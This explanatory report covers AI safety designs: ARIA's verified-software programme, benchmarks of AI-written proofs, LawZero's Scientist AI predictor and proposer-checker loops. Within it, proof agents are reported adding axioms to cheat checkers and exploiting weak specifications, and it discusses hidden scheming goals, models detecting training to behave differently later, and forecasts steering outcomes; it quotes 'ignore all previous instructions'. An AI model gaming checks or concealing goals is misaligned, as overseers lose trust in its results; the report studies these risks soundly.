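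Harm to the outside world is difficult to specify even when everything involved is software. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that engineers do not have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. A supporter of proof-carrying code (programs that come with proofs about their own behaviour) replies that this does not establish what a program might do to other systems. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, but its ordinary requests might still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. Proving that this never happens would require a description of every such server. Designing for verification therefore helps most where people have built the whole system and know its rules.

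Ammann likewise thinks the approach suits electricity grids and supply chains but not chatbots. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the biological proposals as far beyond the state of the art, but he is "broadly a fan" of using AI to develop verified software. He denies that it can replace work on AI safety, and thinks it would be uncompetitive as a substitute for general AI. Supporters and critics therefore come closest to agreeing on verified software, which is also what ARIA funded.

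### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple's 2024 plan had three branches. The first would build a language for world models and specifications, together with a proof checker. The second would fund a single large team to adapt leading AI models to the gatekeeper's tasks, from writing world models to finding proofs. The third would apply safeguarded AI to tasks such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple also hoped that if this route took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way, rivals might find it rational to agree to use frontier AI only behind such safeguards.

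In November 2025 ARIA dropped the branch for specialised AI before choosing a team. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and that general models seemed likely to gain most of the necessary skills soon without a dedicated effort. A dedicated team therefore looked much less valuable than it had at the start, and Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none.

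ARIA later cancelled the next phase of work on physical systems as well, and turned to cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million of a £59 million programme. ARIA writes there that its original plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that progress has falsified this hypothesis. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so defending against an attacker who uses a freely available model requires software without security holes.

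Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, completed the change in the May 2026 plan. The plan moves the £18 million that ARIA had intended for specialised models to tools that "fleets of AI agents" can use to produce formally verified work. It also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely, and focuses instead on making society more resilient.

ARIA therefore no longer treats checking systems and agents as alternatives for producing verified work. Agents search for results and a sound checker accepts or rejects them, so the agents can be general-purpose products that no one fully trusts. The same tools may also make agents more capable. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models with them, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a test suite, and Wei's rule suggests that this would work.

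ARIA's experience does not show whether agents should act in the world without a gatekeeper. The agency weakened its position on gatekeepers because it expected little agreement and saw powerful models spreading, and neither reason bears on whether a gatekeeper would work. Its decisions also rest on forecasts, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann lists as an open question how far the work still depends on agents being reliable. Their reliability probably matters most where they help write the world model and the specification, because a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in either.

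### Software that AI writes and proves

People proved substantial programs correct long before language models could help. One is seL4, the core of an operating system. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But proving programs correct took so much skilled labour, and scaled so poorly to larger programs, that few organisations attempted it.

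AI has reduced that labour quickly. A test called DafnyBench gives models 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and asks them to fill in the hints the verifier needs. The best model succeeded on 68% in June 2024. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports 89% for Claude Opus 4.1, and 96% when counting every program that at least one of several models solved. It also set a harder task, writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this as the largest test of its kind, with more than 12,000 problems. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean, which many mathematicians use. Lean results have since improved. In *WybeCoder* (2026), combining verification methods raised the score on another Lean test from 15%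 to 55% at small computing budgets.

By autumn 2026, agents could prove nearly all the statements in a subset of VeriSoftBench, a Lean test of 500 statements from existing software projects. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without special tools proved 93 to 100 of the 100 statements in the subset. The other 400 may be harder.

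Whole projects are harder because their proofs depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 real software projects to Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. One specification, from a small banking example, is that a new account has a balance of zero. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5 and had 90 minutes per project, proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent. The unproved specifications often depended on a few shared invariants that the agent never found. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.5, so today's agents would probably complete more projects.

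| Test | Task | Size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Complete the proofs of existing programs | 782 programs | 89% for the best model in September 2025 |
| Vericoding | Write a program and its proof | More than 12,000 problems | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| VeriSoftBench | Prove statements about existing projects | 100 of 500 tasks | 93–100% in October 2026 |
| Vero | Write and prove whole projects | 43 projects | 27 complete in August 2026 |

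A sound checker still needs protection from the agents it checks. It accepts whatever follows from the axioms, so an agent that can add an axiom can prove anything. Ye and colleagues copied only the sections the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh version of each project, rejected unapproved axioms and checked for subtler forms of cheating. They rejected the best agent's attempt as cheating for 14% of the specifications it left unproved.

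The specifications themselves had faults. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a given specification, which exposed errors human reviewers had missed. In other cases, agents swapped a hard-to-verify algorithm for a simpler, less efficient one. The new program met every specification because none required the original's efficiency.

Proof may also cover only part of a program. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. AI agents wrote its core and proved it correct, but the outer layer, which handles interaction with the rest of the computer, has no proof. The whole program passed 265 tests covering its 47 instructions and ran for 12 hours on automatically varied inputs without crashing. These results are good evidence, though for the outer layer that evidence comes only from testing.

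A program can pass a verifier without being shown to be correct. In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues used an earlier study's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write programs for 164 simple problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement for their output, so the verifier had shown little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately defined specification. The method did not require one, so its acceptance rate does not measure the share of correct programs.

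A program's stated requirement can also be too weak. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification.

Vempaty and colleagues' own system writes a specification first and ties every proof to it, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on a set of 208 Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on a set of 687. A few of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust, but most of them probably come from specifications that missed part of the requirement. The verifier's false acceptance rate in the earlier formula is therefore zero when measured against the specification, but well above zero when measured against what the user wanted.

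As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Part of that audit can be automated. Vempaty and colleagues recommend testing a specification on answers known to be wrong. For example, a specification that accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7 fails this test.

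## Predictors trained to have no stake in the outcome

Proof checkers can't answer questions that nobody can put into equations, such as whether a chatbot's reply will leave a lonely user worse off, or whether a chemistry answer will help a poisoner. These questions require a model that estimates the probability of harm. Users then depend on its estimate, which might be skewed if the model has learned to please people or protect itself.

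Scientist AI is a design meant to rule this out. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, originated it and set it out with colleagues in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper's abstract traces the dangers of AI agents to the way companies now train them. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the alternative. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* presented the formal argument in 2026. In it, Bengio and colleagues blame two current training practices. Models first learn to imitate human text, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation in the process. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of. After a run of incidents with agents in 2026, Bengio returned to the causes of misbehaviour in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

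*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence. A weighing scale has hardly any affordances because it can only display a number. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning. LawZero wants a predictor that is highly intelligent, has few affordances and is "disinterested", meaning that it has no preferences about what happens.

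### Rewarding honest probabilities

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score, one of the simplest, squares the gap between the two, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 70% but is free to report any figure q. The expected penalty is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q².

| Reported chance of rain | Expected penalty, squared gap | Expected penalty, plain gap |
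|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, reporting 70% gives the smallest squared penalty on average. A penalty based on the plain gap between the forecast and the outcome rewards the forecaster for pretending to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report always does best on average.

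Proper scoring rules also reward a calibrated forecaster for distinguishing days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely. If it rains on 70% of days, forecasting 70% every day gives an average penalty of 0.21. Forecasting 90% on half the days and 50% on the rest lowers the average penalty to 0.17 if both forecasts are calibrated.

A small change to the rule can introduce a preference. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose developers put double weight on one category. If the rule penalizes missing rain twice as heavily as wrongly predicting it, the forecaster's best report rises from 70% to about 82%. The forecaster still responds to the evidence, but it now leans towards rain because someone chose unequal penalties.

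A scoring rule needs an outcome, but nobody records one for most written claims. It also rewards honest forecasting only if the forecast does not change the event. Much of the design of Scientist AI deals with these two problems.

### Learning from claims without repeating them

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so if the internet filled up with pages declaring that the Earth is flat, a model trained on them would become more likely to write the same thing. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites each record so that it is true even if the claim it contains is false. One example in the 2026 paper is a record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is accurate although the claim is false. A thousand more such pages would teach the predictor about the people who write them without necessarily changing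 its estimate of the Earth's shape.

Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Everything else enters by default as a communication act, with its source, venue and date. For example, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which attackers use to hijack chatbots, becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some resistance to such attacks, but their safety argument does not cover these attacks.

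Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but leave the algorithm for later. Separating facts from claims will need judgement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists the link between smoking and lung cancer as a factual statement, whereas Bengio and colleagues' paper treats published scientific theories as claims, so the predictor need not accept the current consensus. A wrongly sorted record would mislead the predictor about the evidence, and the paper proposes data quality checks to catch such errors. The guarantees assume that the predictor has learned only from sorted data, so LawZero cannot simply start from an existing language model, though Bengio and colleagues think experiments that do so could provide useful evidence.

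The predictor then learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all these records. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior probability and updating it on the evidence. Suppose a software vendor announces that its update will stop the bank's double payments. Before the announcement, the chance that the update works was 30%. The vendor would announce success 95% of the time if the update worked, and 80% of the time if it did not, since vendors like to announce things. The posterior is

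(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 34%.

The announcement barely changes the probability that the update works. An independent tester then reports finding no double payments. The tester would report this 90% of the time if the update worked and 10% of the time if it were faulty, so the probability that it works rises to 82%.

The predictor has to do this for a vast number of statements at once and learn how reliable each source is. Nobody can compute this exactly, so developers train a neural network to approximate it. In this design, "honest" means that the prior and the data alone determine the answer the network is trained to approximate. That answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or too few.

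Nobody observes whether most claims are true, so the training signal for truth has to be indirect. Whenever a record shows someone claiming X, the predictor must consider "X is true" as part of the explanation. For example, if a vendor's update works, that helps explain the vendor's announcement, the tester's report and the lack of customer complaints. Bengio and colleagues assume that such facts will come to dominate the predictor's explanations, because one fact can account for many records in many languages, while imitation must account for each record separately. They offer this as a premise to test, and suggest comparing the predictor's answers to closely matched questions, such as whether X is true and whether a given person would say so.

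### Reasons that the predictor can weigh

A quick estimate from a neural network can be incoherent. The design therefore adds a second trained model, the explainer, which proposes statements that bear on a question. Asked whether the update will stop the double payments, it might propose "the receiving banks recognise repeated instruction numbers". The predictor puts this at 80%. It also estimates that the update has a 95% chance of working if the statement is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Together these give

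0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%.

If the predictor had directly answered 60%, its figures would be inconsistent, and training penalises such inconsistency. In use, the system can average over several sets of proposed statements and show the user those statements along with the result.

The explainer proposes statements and the predictor checks them. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the predictor needs to be neutral, because a misleading argument does no harm if a neutral judge evaluates every step. This is right for exact probabilities, because the sum above has the same total whichever statement the explainer picks. But a trained predictor is only roughly coherent, so an explainer could still shift the answer by repeatedly choosing statements that the predictor gets wrong.

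### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the real chance is 99%. Either 5% or 99% would therefore be an accurate forecast. But the expected Brier penalty is 0.0475 for publishing 5% and only 0.0099 for publishing 99%, because the outcome is more certain in the second case. A predictor graded on its published forecasts would score better by publishing 99%, which would almost certainly cause the bank to fail. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a similar example, in which a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

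Consequence invariance is the rule that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Developers may train the predictor to answer questions about the effects of an action, including the release of its own forecast, but they may not reward, rank or select it for what releasing its forecasts brings about. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results and subtler forms of selection, such as saving ten versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose published forecasts came true most often. Events that follow a release can still enter a later model's training data as ordinary records. The earlier model's forecasts may have influenced those events, but its training did not reward it for that influence.

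In the bank example, the predictor estimates how likely the bank would be to fail if the system published 5%, 30% or 99%. Its answers are 5%, 5% and 99%. An ordinary program around the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for figures that would stay correct once published and finds 5% and 99%. It chooses between them by a rule, such as preferring the less harmful one, and publishes 5%. The system still selects one future for the bank, but it does so by a rule that people wrote and can inspect. If no figure would stay correct, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home, the scaffold may publish the one that comes closest to staying correct.

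This works only if the hypothetical answers are accurate, and Fornasiere and colleagues call that an open problem. The system publishes only one figure, so nobody finds out what the others would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain how well this training would carry over to a bank run.

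The paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically. Training is invariant if it treats a predictor the same as a counterpart in which futures that share a past and are equally likely under the prior have been swapped throughout. In one example, a number starts at 0 and repeatedly moves one step left or right, and any published forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right makes itself true. A predictor could use such forecasts to steer the number towards 5, favouring steps to the right from both 3 and −3. But swapping left and right turns a 70% forecast at 3 into a 30% forecast at −3. A fully invariant predictor that forecasts 70% at 3 must therefore forecast 30% at −3, so it cannot steer the number towards 5 from both positions.

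The predictor could still push the number towards 0, because that behaviour stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. More generally, the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse for realistic cases. They require only the training process to be symmetric, because a partly trained predictor will inevitably make asymmetric errors. They concede that this requirement is hard to test from outside.

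### The guardrail's arithmetic

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the predictor for the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, first if the system answers and then if it abstains. It compares the two in log-odds, where a probability p becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.01 if it answers. The log-odds are −6.91 and −4.60, a rise of about 2.3. If the designers set the threshold at 2, the system withholds the answer and returns "noprediction". This threshold blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 7.4 or more.

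In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the statement is true, then a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure will lead to harm, and the user sees neither number.

The rule measures relative change, which produces some odd verdicts at a threshold of 2:

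| Probability of harm if the system abstains | If it answers | Rise in log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.6 | Release |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Release |

The system would withhold an answer that adds nine chances in a million and release one that adds 40 percentage points. Designers can partly correct the first result by treating all tiny probabilities as equal to some minimum, as the paper does in its calculations. To correct the second, they would need a lower threshold or a separate limit on the probability itself.

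Small rises can also add up. If three answers in a row each raise the log-odds by as much as in the third row of the table, the probability of harm climbs from 0.1% to about 11%, even though the guardrail released each one. Bengio and colleagues therefore set another threshold for the whole period of use. They state that following the rule for single answers does not guarantee that a system stays within this threshold, and that someone has to check or assume that it does for each deployment.

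The comparison also assumes that declining to answer is safe. This assumption suits a question about toxins better than a question from a paramedic, and the paper leaves cases where abstaining is risky to separate analysis. People must also choose which harm to guard against. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because developers use it only in the guardrail and the safety analysis, and never train the predictor to pursue or avoid the harm.

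### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above the limit for the whole period of use, compared with a system that always abstains. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they make different mistakes. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

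As a made-up example, suppose that at most one predictor in a billion in any band is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If the limit were one dangerous predictor in 500 instead, the bound would be 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

Training leaves the predictor in some band. In any band, the chance that the predictor is dangerous is at most C times the original share of dangerous predictors there, and that share is at most R. The average over the bands is therefore at most C × R. The difficult part is showing that C and R are small.

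For R, the argument is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor used as a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that slowly harms 100 healthy users, with 100 critical replies to each. The predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

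Assuming that errors are independent is unreliable here, because trained models tend to repeat their mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had this blind spot, R would be at least about 1%, and the bound would be of little use unless C were also very small. Bengio and colleagues count such a systematic misreading as dangerous, but they expect it to raise the loss by conflicting with the predictor's other answers, for example when someone rephrases the question. They also require training to give real weight to questions about harm. But they acknowledge in their appendix that the estimate of rarity weakens if harmful errors barely affect the loss, and a single consistent blind spot could be such an error.

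C depends on consequence invariance. The effects of a predictor's answers never enter the training signal, so training cannot favour a dangerous predictor for the harm it would do. Training could still favour one by accident, if dangerous predictors shared some feature that training rewards. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether quantities visible during training, such as the size of its updates, can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors with similar losses. If they can, C may be large.

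Neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. The paper suggests training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. A weaker result needs neither factor. With enough computing, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe if a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe. This result does not protect against a dangerous predictor partway through training, which the bound is meant to do.

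### Hidden goals and unreported knowledge

Training might produce a goal that nobody rewarded. A network that has to predict scheming people might develop something like a schemer inside it, which gives accurate answers until it has a chance to act. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can model agents without being one, just as a historian can explain a plot without joining it. A hidden schemer would either appear in the explainer's reasons, where people could see it, or have to distort many estimates of harm in a coordinated way, which brings us back to C and R. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it could not track a plan's progress.

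An experiment by LawZero gives some reason for caution. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models as they processed a particular sentence, either by switching off parts of that activity, as developers sometimes do in training, or by adding random noise. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to tell the two disturbances apart. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such a signal to recognise that it is in training. If so, it could give honest estimates during training and different ones afterwards, and a low training loss would be weaker evidence of safety. However, the experiment used ordinary language models and did not test whether they behaved differently when they detected a disturbance.

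The network might also contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the task of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, the predictor might learn to answer "is X true?" with the probability that well-informed people would say so, rather than the probability that X is true. These mostly agree in the training data but differ on questions where people are wrong. The explainer helps because it has to express its reasons in ordinary sentences, which the predictor then evaluates, and reasons that do not support the conclusion raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since a network could contain information that is never expressed in words.

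Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that a partial solution is enough for safety because such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. For a guardrail, this is true only if missing knowledge makes the estimate of harm more cautious. The paper appropriately defines caution as not reporting a probability near zero when the evidence supports a much higher one. But its proof that such reports become rare follows in a few lines from the assumption that the predictor converges on the posterior for the questions people will actually ask, so it gives someone who doubts that assumption no reason to accept the result.

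### What the argument assumes and excludes

Several other premises have the same status. The data must be informative and must not have been chosen to steer the predictor. The processes that produced past events must continue to govern future ones. The predictor must understand statements as its users intend them, including in fields where nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for each premise and say which parts of the argument are informal. In practice, they would allow for error by using wide safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large.

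Outside critics also question whether a system that never acts can learn what causes what. Records may show that two things occur together without showing which causes the other, or whether something else causes both. Scientists often settle this by intervening. The predictor's data would include the results of past experiments, which answers much of the objection for questions people have already studied. For new questions, the scaffold or a person would have to arrange the experiment, and the predictor would receive the results as further data.

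The safety argument covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. It excludes:

- people who misuse an honest predictor;
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing;
- questions designed to trick the system;
- agents that developers build on top of the predictor;
- several predictors that affect one another.

The theorem excludes honest mistakes, which matters for a guardrail. It measures danger by the posterior, meaning what the available evidence supports. If the data contain no hint that a new compound is poisonous, an honest predictor will give it a low probability of harm and the guardrail will let the answer through. The proof about the cooling system had the same weakness. Here the predictor can at least express doubt about its model as a probability, but only about possibilities it gives some weight to.

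LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The paper supports the claim that the training that makes the predictor accurate also penalises the coordinated errors that would make it dangerous. But a guardrail still has to withhold some accurate answers, such as the one about the toxin, so the paper does not fully support the press release's statement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety.

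### What LawZero has built

LawZero has not yet shown a working Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, puts the first demonstrations of working products in 2027. Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail for other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, blocking actions whose estimated risk is too high. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. The most useful early result would probably come from comparing a predictor trained on contextualized data with an ordinary language model of the same size, on questions where popular belief is wrong and on estimates of harm.

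Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 it announced that the chip maker NVIDIA would donate computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). According to Soltys (2026), part of that money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership within Canada.

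Critics fear that the project will come too late, because leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match. But Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. LawZero is already working on extending the predictor into agents, which the 2026 safety argument does not cover.

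## Joining a proposer to a checker

A checker produces nothing by itself. To get schedules, programs or proofs, a designer connects it to a proposer, which today is usually a language model, and runs the pair in a loop:

1. A person gives the proposer a problem and its requirements.
2. The proposer writes a candidate.
3. One or more checkers test the candidate.
4. If it fails, a control program asks the proposer to try again, often showing it the failed candidate and a list of faults.
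5. The loop ends when a candidate passes every checker, or when the budget of attempts, time or money runs out.

Suppose three colleagues want an hour together on Monday. Ana is free from 9:00 to 12:00, Ben has a call from 10:00 to 10:30, and Chen arrives at 10:00. The model proposes 9:00, and the checker reports that Chen has not arrived. The model proposes 10:00, which clashes with Ben's call, and then 10:30, which passes. If Chen arrived at 11:30 instead, every proposal would fail and the loop would stop at its limit. The colleagues could not tell from the failures alone whether no slot existed or the model had missed one.

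### The LLM-Modulo framework

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed LLM-Modulo, a version of this loop for planning tasks (LLM stands for large language model). They were responding to the failures of models that plan alone. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, GPT-4 wrote correct plans for 210 of 600 problems. When researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions but left the puzzle otherwise unchanged, it solved one. An ordinary planning program does equally well with either set of names. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans similar to ones in their training data, and that models should supply ideas for other programs to check.

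In their framework, the model also converts each plan into a format the checkers can read, suggests details missing from a vague request, and helps experts write down the rules of a domain, such as what each action requires and changes. People must confirm these rules before the checkers apply them, but the loop can then run without human involvement.

If the checkers are sound, every plan the system outputs meets the requirements they test. The system outputs a plan only if the model proposes one that passes.

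*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the framework on four kinds of scheduling. Each answer went first to a checker that tested only its format, then to the checkers for the task. A control program combined any errors they found into one message and sent it back with the original request and the failed answer. The loop ran for at most ten rounds.

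| Task | Requests | What the checkers test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itinerary | 180 | The user's constraints and common-sense rules | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip through several cities | 1,600 | Length of stays, available flights, being in the right city for events | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
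| Meeting friends around a city | 1,000 | Whether each meeting is possible at that time and place | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a slot in calendars | 1,000 | Clashes with anyone's schedule | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

On the travel requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 8 correct itineraries alone and 45 in a loop with a checker. For the other 135 requests, the loop returned nothing, whereas the model alone would have returned a faulty itinerary. This is an improvement that the scores do not show, because a traveller who gets no itinerary at least knows to look elsewhere.

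The scores also show how much the loop depends on its proposer. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 39.4% chance of success on every trip request in every round, it would have solved more than 99% of them within ten rounds. The loop solved 47%, so the model must have kept failing on the same requests. On the hardest requests, trips through ten cities, the loop raised the number of correct answers from 8 to only 15 out of 200.

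By contrast, the loop with GPT-4o solved 40% of the trip requests, while ten independent attempts with a 3.4% chance each could have solved at most about 29%. Later attempts must therefore have had better odds than the first, presumably because the feedback identified errors that were easy to fix.

Stechly and colleagues found that the amount of feedback often made no difference. In their GPT-4 experiments, most of the gain from a sound checker remained when the model was simply given the same question again. Their checkers were simple. A mathematics library worked out the answer for puzzles that combine four numbers to make 24, a short program checked that each connected pair of points in a graph had different colours, and a standard planning tool followed each plan step by step. The two studies are consistent if feedback helps partly by making the next attempt different. Gundawar and colleagues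 had their models always give the most likely answer, so without new text in the request the answer would have been unlikely to change.

Gundawar and colleagues write that every output of the loop is guaranteed correct, but the guarantee covers only the requirements the checkers test. The task about meeting friends asks for a schedule that includes as many friends as possible, but its checker tests only whether the schedule is feasible, so a schedule with a single friend could pass. The checkers for all four tasks were programs that the benchmarks already used for grading, but outside a benchmark somebody has to write them. After small corrections, checkers written by GPT-4-Turbo worked as well as the originals, but the researchers had those originals to compare them with. In a new domain, a mistake in a checker written by a model could go unnoticed.

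All these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the claim that language models cannot plan or check their own work is less accurate for newer ones. The newer models that Stav and colleagues tested often solved logic problems at the first attempt. The loop has become more useful on problems far too hard for one attempt, where the proposer may be a large group of agents.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

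The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. According to statements A and B, flows with no outside force always stay smooth, in infinite space or in repeating space. According to C and D, some flow breaks down under a smooth outside force.

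OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved versions C and D of the problem. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

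OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and proved that a singularity can form in such a fluid with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. It switched them to a better version of the model when one became available, and used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

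The agents did the mathematics, but people chose the problems, moved the agents between them and decided when to share results. OpenAI mentions Lean only for the last 17 hours. During the 88 hours before that, the agents and the people directing them probably relied on their own judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing. This arrangement is looser than LLM-Modulo, where every candidate goes to the checkers.

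An exact checker also reduces what other people have to take on trust once the work is finished. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the Lean proof through a checker, without taking the company's word for the mathematics. If the checker sometimes accepted wrong proofs, each of the 10,000 agents would also have been a source of convincing mistakes.

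Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost of the search at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of words that language models write, in their work on Navier–Stokes. A sound checker makes it safe to extend such a search for as long as someone will pay for it, but provides no way to determine when to give up.

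In November, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used AI to prove that a singularity can form in a fluid with no outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) announced the result to other mathematicians. At least some of the agents that OpenAI had set to prove that unforced flows stay smooth were therefore looking for a proof that does not exist.

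### Two factoring records and an unexplained enzyme

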